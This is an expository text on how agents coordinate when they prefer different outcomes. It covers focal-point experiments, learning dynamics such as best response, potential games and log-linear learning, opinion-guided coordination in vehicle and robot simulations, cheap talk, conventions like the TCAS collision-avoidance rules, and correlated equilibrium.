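In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate by noticing something that stands out for reasons other than its payoff, and expecting others to notice it too. He called this a focal point. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) retells one of his examples, in which a couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Both might go to the lost-and-found desk, because each expects the other to think of it.

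Schelling tested focal points in informal experiments where all the agreements were equally good for everyone. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have replicated his results widely since 1994. He also expected focal points to work when people want different agreements, because the need to agree would outweigh the conflict and people would accept whatever signal they had.

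Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They paired each student anonymously with a classmate, and each student circled X or Y. In one version, both students earned $5 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. X stands out slightly because it comes first, and 76% of the students chose it. In the other versions, one player earned a little more if both chose Y, and the other earned a little more if both chose X. The instructions stated both players' payoffs, so the students knew more about each other than the agents in the running example do.

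When payoffs were equal, two randomly drawn players had a 64% chance of making the same choice. When each player stood to gain 10 cents more from one of the agreements, the chance fell to 38%, lower than if everyone had tossed a coin.

van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated the games with 142 students in Germany in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*. The students played in teams of two, and each wrote to a teammate to suggest a choice and explain it. They could not write to the other team. The payoffs had the same numbers but in a laboratory currency worth 0.40 euros a unit.

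| Payoffs if the players agree | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|--|--|--|
| 5 each, on X or Y | 64% | 93% |
| 5 for one and 5.10 for the other | 38% | 49% |
| 5 for one and 6 for the other | 46% | 49% |
| 5 for one and 10 for the other | 47% | 50% |

The rates differ between the two experiments, but in both, the first small difference in payoffs did nearly all the damage.

The students' explanations suggest why. With equal payoffs, students treated X as the natural choice in 48 of the 56 messages that showed some strategic thinking. With payoffs of 5 and 6, they did so in only 8 of 91, while in 69 they assumed that an unreflective opponent would go for the higher payoff. One student recommended the team's own favourite, expecting the other team to give in because only the equivalent of 4 euro cents was at stake. Another proposed giving way and hoped that the other side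 had not had the same idea. The counts are approximate, because assistants had to interpret the messages and at first agreed on only 60% of their classifications. But they fit level-k reasoning, in which people start from what each side wants and overlook the label.

Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Isoni and colleagues had players silently claim one of two discs, and both players earned nothing if they claimed the same one. When the discs were worth £10 and £11 and neither stood out, only 21% of players who claimed a single disc took the more valuable one, so two such players would often both claim the £10 disc. When the discs were worth £4 and £17, 73% took the more valuable one, so two such players would often both claim the £17 disc. At either rate, they would claim different discs less than half the time.

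#### Higher stakes and unequal shares

Raising the stakes may not help people agree when they prefer different outcomes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the payoffs in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, an experiment in which 288 students each chose once between A and B. When the players had no conflict, raising the reward from £5 to £15 increased the matching rate from 72% to 96%. When each player preferred a different agreement, the rate was about 50% whether the lower payoff was £0.50, £5 or £15.

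In the equilibrium where both players randomise, they would choose the same option 49.6% of the time in these games. The observed rate is close to that, but this is weak evidence that people play the equilibrium, because the rate is 50% whenever players on one side choose A and B equally often, whatever the other side does. Parravano and Poulsen could not distinguish the students' choices from coin tosses.

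In all these games, conflict came with inequality, because one player earned more under any agreement. Isoni and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 200 participants. They placed one disc closer to each player, so that claiming the closer disc was the obvious solution. When all payoffs were equal, players succeeded 80% of the time. When one player earned more whichever disc each took, so that payoffs were unequal but the players had no conflict over the discs, they succeeded 73% of the time. When both wanted the same disc, the rate was 51%. Players tolerated large inequalities as long as they did not have to compete over who earned more.

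Inequality may help agents agree in some cases. *Beyond Hawks and Doves* describes an experiment in which two groups compete for a scarce resource and one group is stronger from the start. This makes some equilibria more equal than others, which gives people who dislike inequality a reason to prefer them. The weaker group also loses less if coordination fails, which changes the risks.

#### Making the label more obvious

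Rojo Arjona and colleagues suspected that the labels X and Y were too weak. They showed 210 participants pies with one red slice and between one and ten white slices, and paid pairs who picked the same slice. The red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. In four games where the players wanted different slices, the success rate was 49–50% with two slices and 57–61% with eleven. The rise wasn't steady, and in the game with the sharpest conflict the rate fell to 42% with three slices. In the game without conflict, the rate rose from 58% with two slices to 85% with eleven. A stronger label therefore helps even when players' interests conflict, but about four in ten attempts still fail with eleven slices.

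Experience with obvious cases may help more. In a second experiment, 98 people saw all four kinds of pie. Even when the pie had only two slices and the players' interests conflicted, they chose red 66–85% of the time, compared with 53–55% among people who had seen only two-slice pies. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that participants learned to coordinate on the red slice from pies with more slices, then did the same on pies with fewer.

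Even when their interests don't conflict, people can fail to use a focal point. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner. When the options were two little-known American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and pairs matched no more often than they would have by chance. But 92% of another group picked Shanghai when the task was to agree on which item was different. The odd one out was easy to identify, but most people didn't use it to coordinate when the alternatives were famous.

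A label also carries no information about costs. In the running example, "option 1" stands out for the same reason as X, but agreeing on it would cost 17 instead of 13. Relying on labels can do harm, as in one of the pie games, where a white slice paid both players £11 and the red slice paid both £10. With only those two slices, players succeeded 93% of the time, nearly always on the white one. With eleven slices, 27% of choices went to the red slice, and the success rate fell to 59%.

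## Can agents reach one choice by adjusting to each other?

Agents that choose once, without talking, often end up on different options, but many real agents can try again. A driver can back up, and a colleague can propose another time. Suppose the two agents in the running example can see each other's latest choice and revise their own, round after round. Under the simplest rule, each agent plays its best response to the other's last choice. Such an agent is stepwise rational, meaning it chooses what is best at the current step without planning for later ones.

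### Moving together, in turn or at random

Suppose each agent starts on its own favourite, so agent 1 is on option 2 and agent 2 is on option 1. If both revise at once, each switches to the option the other is leaving. In the next round they swap back. They never agree, and each loses 20 in every round.

If the agents take turns, one move is enough to bring them to the same option. When agent 1 moves first, it joins agent 2 on option 1 and cuts its cost from 20 to 10, and agent 2 then has no reason to move. When agent 2 moves first, both end up on option 2. The first mover gives up its favourite, so the order of moves decides the outcome. If each agent starts on the other's favourite instead, moving first is an advantage because that agent can switch to the option it prefers. In both cases, the agents can now disagree about who goes first.

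Agents don't need to take turns revising if they switch at random. Suppose both revise at once, and after a mismatch each independently switches with probability one half. Each round then has a one-half chance that exactly one of them switches, which brings them into agreement. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they still disagree after five is about 3%. They are equally likely to settle on either option, so the average total cost of their agreement is 15, the same as with a coin toss.

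The harm from delay depends on what the agents do in each round. If they only announce what they intend to do, a mismatched round wastes a little time. If they act in every round, they mismatch twice on average, counting the one they started with, and lose 80 in total, or 20 times the difference between the two options.

An agent that plans ahead has a reason to break the coin rule. If agent 1 never switches while agent 2 keeps tossing its coin, half the rounds still end in agreement, but always on option 2, which is agent 1's favourite. Agent 1 gets its way without waiting any longer. Agent 2 can reason the same way, and if neither ever switches, they never agree.

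The agent with more to gain has more reason to hold out. Suppose the agents face the same choice every day, and each expects the other to give in tomorrow. Compared with giving way, one more day of mismatch adds 10 to agent 1's costs. Winning then saves it 6 a day, so it recovers the loss in two days. Agent 2 adds 11 to its costs to save 2 a day, so it needs six days to recover. This favours option 2, which has the lower total cost, but only if agent 2 can tell that agent 1 has more to gain.

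### Potential games

Turn-taking works in the running example because any move that lowers the mover's cost also ends the mismatch. Potential games are a large family of games with a similar property. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, define them by a single function Φ, the potential, which gives a number to every joint choice. When one agent changes its choice alone, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. Written with costs instead of payoffs, the condition is

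cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

In these games, one-at-a-time best response always ends. Agents move only when moving lowers their own cost, so every move lowers Φ, and the agents can never return to an earlier joint choice. There are finitely many joint choices, so the moves must stop. They can stop only where no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own choice, which is a Nash equilibrium.

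The proof requires Φ to fall whenever the mover's cost falls, but the two amounts can differ. The running example meets this weaker condition if Φ is 1 when the agents' choices differ and 0 when they match. The proof fails when several agents move at once, because two moves that would each lower Φ alone can together leave it unchanged, as happens when the agents swap options forever.

Outside such special families, best response and similar rules may not converge, as Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo point out in *Dynamics in near potential games*. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* describes an intermediate class of games, in which some sequence of improving moves leads from any starting point to an equilibrium, but other sequences can cycle. In these games, a scheduler that forbids certain moves can guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium.

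Agents can reach an equilibrium without agreeing. Suppose three agents start on three different options, and each loses 20 unless all three agree. If one agent moves, the other two still disagree, so it gains nothing. The mismatch is therefore an equilibrium, and agents who take turns choosing their best response have no reason to leave it. This game has nine equilibria in which nobody randomises, and six of them are mismatches. Taking turns would work better if partial agreement were worth something, because each agent would then have a reason to join the largest group.

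### Rules that use only an agent's own costs

Best response suits agents that want to keep their costs private, because each agent needs to see what the others do but not what it costs them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call any rule with this property uncoupled and ask whether some uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, under specific conditions, no adjustment rule guarantees convergence to equilibrium. The rule must run in continuous time, involve no chance, and set each agent's movement as a smooth function of the current strategies and that agent's own payoffs. It must also be stable, so that small departures from the equilibrium shrink at an exponential rate. Hart and Mas-Colell consider only games with a single equilibrium, where there is nothing to select and convergence should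 be easiest. They give examples of games where every such rule fails, either for the game itself or for one with nearly the same payoffs, however small the allowed difference in payoffs. Under these conditions, the agents' ignorance of each other's payoffs is enough to cause the failure, whether or not they are rational.

One of the examples shows why. Three players each choose between two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player in the ring. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action with probability one half. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can create a new equilibrium in which player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51 and the others stay at one half. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at 0.51 in the original game when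 the others are at one half. Player 1 therefore has no tendency to return to one half, and the same is true of the other two players. So the diagonal entries are all zero in the matrix that describes movement near the equilibrium. Stability requires all the matrix's eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is impossible because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero.

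The theorem rules out a universal rule, but some rules can still work in particular families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list exceptions, including two-player potential games and games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which the agents' choices depend on each other as if they followed a common signal.

Agents can be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in more games if they can choose at random and remember past rounds. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies agents that choose in rounds rather than in continuous time and can randomise. No rule that uses only the last round's choices is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game that has one in which nobody randomises. But in two-player games where every choice has exactly one best response, agents do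 reach one if each keeps its choice when it was a best response and otherwise picks one of its actions at random. In the running example, this is the coin rule. It takes longer with more options, because two mismatched agents that each pick at random from m options match with probability 1/m. With 24 options, they take 24 rounds on average to match.

Remembering two rounds instead of one is enough for any number of agents to settle on an equilibrium, if the game has one in which nobody randomises. Under this rule, an agent repeats its choice if no agent changed its choice between the last two rounds and its own choice was a best response to the others. Otherwise it chooses at random. Eventually the agents play the same equilibrium twice in a row, and after that nobody changes. If every equilibrium involves randomising, longer memories bring the agents' long-run behaviour close to one.

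Hart and Mas-Colell describe these rules as forms of exhaustive search, and they are slow. With two agents and 24 options, the two-round rule would take roughly 14,000 rounds, because the agents have to pick the same option by chance twice in a row. With three or more agents, the rule can also settle on one of the mismatches described above, since those are equilibria too. More sensible behaviour doesn't necessarily help. In the three-player ring, agents that only avoid whichever action is currently worst never reach the equilibrium.

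Computation is another obstacle in general, but hardly one for agents that pick from a short list, because they already know the equilibria. Under standard assumptions, even a central computer cannot quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, so simple learning rules cannot either, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) shows that a single step of one rule that does lead to equilibrium is as hard as computing the equilibrium outright.

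### Log-linear learning

Best response stops at the first agreement the agents happen to reach, even if its total cost is higher. Log-linear learning gives them a way out by allowing occasional bad moves. In each round, chance picks one agent to revise its choice while the others repeat theirs. The agent then takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β measures how closely it sticks to best responses. If agent 2 is on option 1, agent 1 chooses option 1 with probability

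e^(−10β) / (e^(−10β) + e^(−20β)).

This is 50% when β is 0, 88% when β is 0.2 and more than 99.99% when β is 1. Agents make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more.

Under log-linear learning in a potential game, the long-run share of time the agents spend at each joint choice is proportional to e^(−βΦ). As β rises, they spend almost all of their time at the joint choice with the lowest potential. According to Maddux and colleagues, many simple rules reach some equilibrium in potential games, but log-linear learning is the only one known to reach the equilibrium with the lowest potential.

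*Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) notes that the standard analysis depends on an exact potential. The running example does not quite have one. In one circuit of the four cells of its cost table, the mover's cost changes by +10, −11, +16 and −13. These changes would add up to 0 with an exact potential, but they add up to 2. Multiplying agent 1's costs by 12/13 makes the sum 0. This is equivalent to giving the two agents slightly different values of β. Option 2 then has the lower potential, by about 1.8.

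The figures below follow from that adjustment.

| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|--|--|--|
| Time on option 2 compared with option 1 | 6 times as long | 34 times as long |
| Average wait to get from option 1 to option 2 | About 40,000 rounds | More than 400 million rounds |

At one round a second, those waits come to about 11 hours and 13 years. A higher β makes the agents more likely to stay with the better option once they reach it, but it also makes the mistakes that would get them there much rarer.

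With two agents and two options, the option with the lowest potential is the risk-dominant one, which may not have the lowest total cost. Maddux and colleagues call the equilibrium with the best potential "efficient", but it is best for the group only if the designer has set up the game so that the potential improves and worsens with the group's welfare.

They also prove the first limit on how long log-linear learning takes in potential games in general. The limit grows moderately as the desired accuracy increases but exponentially with the number of agents. No better analysis can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions, because getting close to the best potential is an NP-complete problem, one of a class with no known fast solution. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies the rule so that the worst-case time grows roughly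 in proportion to the number of agents, provided that payoffs depend only on how many members of each of a few groups choose each action. This result doesn't cover airlines that each have their own private costs for every plan.

### How conventions form

Strangers who meet only once cannot adjust to each other over many rounds, but they can learn from other people's earlier meetings. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, models a large population whose members meet at random to play the same game. Each member sees a sample of what others did in the past and plays a best response to it, apart from occasional mistakes. Members don't need to know one another's payoffs. Young proves that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium, and shows how to work out which one. That equilibrium serves as a convention, a rule known to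 all that singles out one option.

Suppose many pairs like agents 1 and 2 meet, everyone samples 20 earlier meetings, and one choice in every hundred is a mistake. If the convention is option 1, people in agent 1's role abandon it once at least 8 of the 20 partners in their sample chose option 2 by mistake, because they prefer option 2 whenever the chance of their partner choosing it is above 38%. If the convention is option 2, people in agent 2's role are the easiest to move away from it, but that takes 10 mistakes. The two extra mistakes make leaving option 2 roughly 10,000 times less likely than leaving option 1, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time on option 2.

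The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. The chance that eight particular people all make the mistake is 1 in 10¹⁶. In practice, a population that starts with option 1 would keep it, whatever its disadvantages, and an observer would see a convention fixed by history. Smaller samples shorten the wait, because fewer mistakes can then change people's minds.

### Reading the other agent's intention

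Two vehicles meeting in a narrow street have only seconds to coordinate, so they can't adjust to each other over thousands of rounds. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, by Qi and colleagues, proposes a faster kind of adjustment, in which each agent keeps every option open until the other's behaviour shows which one to carry out.

The method starts from a set P of all pairs of actions that carry out some option, and both agents know this set. It then sorts each agent's actions:

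- An action is rational if it completes an option together with at least one action of the other agent.
- An action is robust if it completes an option whichever rational action the other agent takes.

aᵢ is rational if (aᵢ, aⱼ) is in P for some aⱼ, and robust if (aᵢ, aⱼ) is in P for every rational aⱼ. Rationality here is a much weaker requirement than minimising cost, since an agent need only be willing to play its part in some option.

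In the running example, both options are rational for both agents and neither is robust, so neither agent can guarantee agreement alone. But if agent 1 knows which option agent 2 is leaning towards, choosing that option is robust against everything agent 2 might still do. Qi and colleagues therefore divide each agent's actions into two groups and have the other agent estimate which group the action will come from. They prove that a strategy of this kind can coordinate with every rational partner that has fixed its action if and only if it pairs each group with a fixed reply that is robust against all rational actions in that group. One such pairing is "if the other goes left, go right".

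#### The opinion equation

Each agent carries a number zᵢ, its opinion. The sign shows which way the agent is leaning, and 0 is neutral. With equal weight on an agent's own opinion and the other's, the opinion changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = −d·zᵢ + ρ·tanh(κ(zᵢ + γzⱼ) + bᵢ).

The term −d·zᵢ pulls the opinion back to neutral. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and keeps opinions from growing without limit. The number ρ sets how strongly the agent reacts, κ scales the opinions, and bᵢ is a preference the agent had from the start. The sign γ is 1 if the agents need to lean the same way, as in the running example, and −1 if they need opposite roles, as in the narrow street.

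Take γ = 1 and no initial preferences. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's makes the tanh terms cancel, so the difference between the opinions always shrinks towards zero. Adding the equations gives, for the sum s = z₁ + z₂,

ds/dt = −d·s + 2ρ·tanh(κs).

Near zero, tanh(κs) is approximately κs, so the sum changes at a rate of (2ρκ − d)·s. If ρ is below the threshold d/(2κ), the sum shrinks and both agents return to neutral. Above the threshold, the sum grows and any slight shared leaning becomes a firm choice by both. When γ is −1, the difference grows and the sum shrinks, so the agents move into opposite roles. In the example of two robots and two charging bays, d, ρ and κ are all 3, so ρ is above the threshold of 0.5 and the opinions settle close to 1 and −1.

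Qi and colleagues present this as a way for identical agents to take different roles, which ordinary deterministic programs cannot do from identical positions. It works by magnifying a small difference between the agents' opinions, so their opinions must differ at least slightly at the start. The guarantee therefore covers almost every starting point.

#### Estimating an opinion from motion

The equation uses the other agent's opinion, which a vehicle cannot see. It can see the other vehicle move, however, and compares the motion with what each manoeuvre would look like. For a manoeuvre that involves movement, the score is the cosine of the angle between the observed direction and the expected one, or 0 if the cosine is negative. For waiting, the score is 1 when the vehicle stands still and falls to 0 at normal speed. The vehicle takes the best score among the rational manoeuvres on each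 side, d⁺ and d⁻, and calculates

estimated opinion ≈ k·(d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻),

where k sets the scale. Suppose the choice is between driving straight on and turning left into the side space. A vehicle heading exactly halfway between the two scores 0.71 for both, and the estimate is 0. As it straightens up, the estimate moves towards "driving through", the observer's opinion moves towards "pulling aside", and the observer's own motion soon makes that visible in turn.

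The guarantee requires estimates good enough to make the two opinions match, and enough time for the opinions to settle before the next action.

#### Results in simulation

In the narrow-street test, each vehicle can go forward, back, left or right, or wait. For each position, a program first lists every pair of manoeuvres that are best responses to each other. Qi and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing among these pairs. One always takes role A and another always takes role B, which correspond to the two ways of passing. A third gives priority to the vehicle nearer the narrow part. The fourth is the opinion-guided strategy, with a random initial preference for each vehicle. The table gives the number of successes in 100 runs for each pairing of strategies.

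| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: fixed on A | Fixed on B | Priority rule | Opinion-guided |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Fixed on A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Fixed on B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When both vehicles use the priority rule, it still fails in 24 runs. If they are almost equally far from the narrow part, noise and delay can lead them to different conclusions about which is nearer. Opinions are less sensitive to such errors, because a brief misreading seldom changes where they settle. Against a partner with a fixed role, the priority rule does little better than chance, because it does not depend on what the partner is doing.

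The two robot arms that sort cubes across a shared table are a harder test because they have to settle their roles repeatedly. Each arm has two opinions, one for the left or right half of the table and one for passing above or below the other arm. The arms separate sideways when reaching for cubes and vertically when carrying them across. When the arms adjusted to each other, they finished in all 20 trials. With one arm as permanent leader they finished in 11, because the other arm kept waiting whenever the leader was delayed, and without any coupling they finished in 3. In one run, the arm that passed above at the first crossing passed below at the second, which could not have happened with a fixed leader.

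Qi and colleagues also simulated a car joining a motorway. It merged safely in all 100 trials with cars driving at fixed speeds and in all 100 with cars using the opinion-guided strategy. In a model neighbourhood, ten vehicles all reached their goals, though each met at most one other at a time. All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the partners were willing to carry out at least one of the options.

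#### Stubborn partners

The table also shows that a vehicle with a fixed role always gets its way against an opinion-guided one. If most cars on the road adapt, a company therefore gains by selling a car that never gives way. But if two companies do this, their cars block each other every time they meet. The companies then face the same kind of choice in picking software as their cars face in the street.

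Strong preferences can have the same effect even when both agents use the opinion equation. The stability analysis sets the initial preferences to zero. Suppose instead that the agents in the running example prefer different options equally strongly, so that b₁ = −b₂, and that d, ρ and κ are again equal to 3. If the preferences are stronger than about 1.5, the equation has a stable state in which each agent stays on its own favourite. With weaker preferences the agents can agree, but nothing in the method favours the option with the lower total cost. An owner who wanted to win could also set its agent's preference higher than its real stake justifies.

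#### More agents and more options

The proofs cover two agents that choose between two alternatives. With three agents, opposite signs no longer give each agent a different role. Qi and colleagues let an agent hold several opinions at once, as with the robot arms, but each opinion is a separate yes-or-no decision.

Arrival orders show why separate decisions are not enough. Four aircraft form six pairs, and each pair could settle which of the two goes first. That gives 64 combinations, but only 24 put all four aircraft in a consistent order. The other 40 contain a circle, such as aircraft 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1.

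Before they meet, both agents must also know the same set of options, the same division of actions into groups and the same pairing rule, which Qi and colleagues compare to the traffic conventions that drivers learn. In the narrow-street test, each vehicle also knows where the other wants to go.

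## Do talk, fixed rules or a shared signal settle the choice?

Agents that adjust to each other usually lose something through some failed attempts. They could avoid these losses by settling on a choice before they act, either by telling each other their plans, following a rule they both already know, or letting a random device choose.

### Talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and comes with no proof. Self-interested agents can still have good reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. The message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed the message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

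Suppose only agent 1 can speak, and it announces option 2. If agent 2 believes this and chooses option 2, agent 1 loses 4 by keeping its word and 20 by breaking it. If agent 1 secretly meant to choose option 1, it would not want agent 2 to choose option 2, because their choices would not match. The message passes both tests, so agent 2 can safely follow it, and loses 9 by doing so.

If both agents speak at once, agent 1 announces option 2 and agent 2 announces option 1. Either message would be believable alone, but together they don't settle the choice.

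Talk still helps in this case. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) shows this for two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each firm announces "in" or "out". If one says "in" and the other says "out", that settles which firm enters, a step that *Notes on Item 30* (Rasmusen, 2001) identifies as the key to the result. If both say the same thing, they are back where they would have been without talking. Farrell found that talk improves coordination but can't make it complete if there is even a little conflict.

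The same reasoning applies to the running example if both agents know all the costs. In each round they announce an option simultaneously, and if their announcements match, they act on that option. If they still don't match in the last round, they play the equilibrium in which each randomises independently. In the table, both are assumed to randomise their announcements too, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change.

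| Who announces | Chance of agreement | Expected cost to agents 1 and 2 |
|--|--|--|
| Nobody | 49% | 13.8, 14.0 |
| Both, one round | 73% | 11.1, 11.1 |
| Both, up to three rounds | 87% | 10.0, 9.1 |
| Only agent 1 | 100% | 4, 9 |
| Only agent 2 | 100% | 10, 7 |

Further rounds barely raise the chance of agreement, which levels off at about 88%, because an agent that expects another round has less reason to give way in this one. The expected costs approach 10 and 9, the costs each agent would bear if it let the other choose. Farrell and Rabin cite a general result of this kind: with enough rounds of talk, no player should expect to do worse than in the other player's favourite equilibrium.

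Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested these arrangements on people. In a "battle of the sexes" game, two players want to agree but prefer different agreements. Players agreed most often when only one could send a message, less often with three rounds of messages from both, less still with one round from both, and least often with no messages. This matches the order in the table. However, part of the gap between one speaker and two may come from the particular game. According to Farrell and Rabin, many players announced plans they had no reason to carry out, apparently hoping for a better payoff than either agreement offered.

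Agents coordinate better when only one of them speaks, because there is only one proposal to follow. The speaker also gets its favourite option, so the agents have a reason to argue about who speaks. If they toss a coin to decide, their expected costs are 7 and 8.

#### Talking about costs

Agents could also tell each other how much they have at stake and then choose the option with the smaller total loss. A claim about stakes fails the self-signalling test, because each agent wants the other to think its stakes are high whether or not they are.

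*Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people exaggerate in this situation. Each player earned 1 from their favourite agreement and nothing from a mismatch. The other agreement paid them either 0.65 or 0.9, and only they knew which. Before choosing, either one player or both reported this value. When only one player reported, a player whose value was 0.9 could gain by reporting 0.65, because the listener would then be more likely to accept the speaker's favourite.

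About 80% of reports were nevertheless honest. Payoffs were highest with one speaker, lower with two and lowest without talk. When two honest speakers report the same value, their reports give them no reason to favour either option, so in theory they should randomise and mismatch about half the time. With one speaker, both players can act on the same report.

This is good news for coworkers choosing shared software, one of the situations Cabrales and colleagues have in mind. We can infer little from it about programs that minimise their own costs, since they would misreport whenever doing so lowered those costs. Honesty may not last among people either, as Cabrales and colleagues cite evidence that aversion to lying weakens with experience.

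Park (2002) showed in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms* that talk can in principle lead selfish firms with private information to an efficient outcome in every case, and that taking turns to speak makes a wider range of efficient outcomes possible. But any game with cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the talk. Farrell and Rabin consider that equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. Companies that build separate driving programs would first have to agree on what their programs' messages mean.

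#### Talking only within groups

With many agents, letting everyone talk to everyone can be worse than restricting who talks to whom. In *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025) study agents that each choose one of several identical resources, such as roads, and do worse the more crowded their choice is. They assume that agents who can talk will settle on a plan if everyone in the conversation expects to do equally well under it, nobody gains by breaking it alone, and no other plan would help someone without hurting anyone else.

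When seven agents choose among three roads, the most even split puts three agents on one road and two on each of the others. If all seven can talk, the three who would be on the crowded road envy the other four, and the discussion may never end. Suppose instead that six of them form two groups of three that talk only among themselves, and the seventh talks to nobody. Each group sends one member down each road, and the seventh picks any road. This always produces the most even split. Nobody has grounds for envy when agreeing to this, because nobody knows what the agents outside their own group will do, and every road looks equally good. If all seven chose at random without talking, they would split this evenly only 29% of the time.

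The method works when the number of agents in each group is a multiple of the number of resources, with at most one smaller group left over. It also depends on the resources looking alike. If the agents know that one of two roads costs 10% more than the other, two agents who can talk may deadlock again.

It also depends on agents wanting to spread out. In a multi-choice consensus problem, every group has to pick the same option, so groups that could not talk to each other would often choose differently. Lee and colleagues do not model the conversation itself, and the deadlock arises because they assume agents reject unequal plans. Both options in the running example are unequal, yet on Farrell's account the agents would still agree most of the time.

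### Fixed rules

A convention can settle the choice before the agents meet if it relies on something all of them can observe and none can easily change. Under the international rules of the air, two aircraft approaching head-on both turn right. When two aircraft converge at an angle, the one with the other on its right gives way.

A rule that always selects the same option needs little enforcement when a mismatch would hurt both agents, because both options are equilibria. Whichever option the rule selects, both agents do at least as well as they would after three rounds of two-way talk. Farrell and Rabin usually prefer talk to convention, because people can fit what they say to the situation, but make an exception when it is unclear who controls the conversation.

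Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their systems exchange messages. Whichever system chooses first sends its choice to the other, which then takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identification number, reverses its choice. Because the addresses differ, two systems running the same program can still take opposite roles.

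A rule works only if everyone follows the same one. On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew obeyed him, and both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

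Rules can also leave some cases open. If drivers must give way to traffic from the right and four cars reach a crossroads at once from four directions, each has to wait for another. Rules based on measurement fail when the measurements are nearly equal, as in the narrow-street simulations when both vehicles were about equally far from the gap. A rule based on identification numbers avoids this because two numbers are never too close to tell apart.

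However, an agent's identification number doesn't reflect how much it cares about the choice. Suppose the agent with the lower number always gets its favourite. The total cost is 13 if that is agent 1 and 17 if it is agent 2, and the same agent wins every time they meet. Taking turns would be fairer, but the total cost would still average 15. A rule can take stakes into account when they are visible, as when drivers make way for an ambulance. This works because the law restricts who may use a siren. If an airline could get priority just by declaring a flight urgent, it would have a reason to do so every time.

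### Shared signals

A random device can share out the advantage that a fixed rule gives to one agent. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. The device draws a joint choice at random and privately recommends to each agent its part. The agents know the probabilities and are free to disobey.

Let z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the device recommends aᵢ to agent i and a₋ᵢ to everyone else. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

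Σ z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the device might have recommended to the others. In words, an agent that has received its recommendation, and expects the others to obey theirs, cannot lower its expected cost by disobeying.

In the running example, the device can be a fair coin that both agents see, where heads means option 1 and tails means option 2.

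| Coin | Agent | Cost if it obeys | Cost if it disobeys | Value in the inequality |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Heads | 1 | 10 | 20 | ½ × (10 − 20) = −5 |
| Heads | 2 | 7 | 20 | ½ × (7 − 20) = −6.5 |
| Tails | 1 | 4 | 20 | ½ × (4 − 20) = −8 |
| Tails | 2 | 9 | 20 | ½ × (9 − 20) = −5.5 |

All four values are negative, so neither agent gains by disobeying. The expected costs are 7 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2. These are little more than half the expected costs when each agent randomises separately, entirely because the agents never mismatch.

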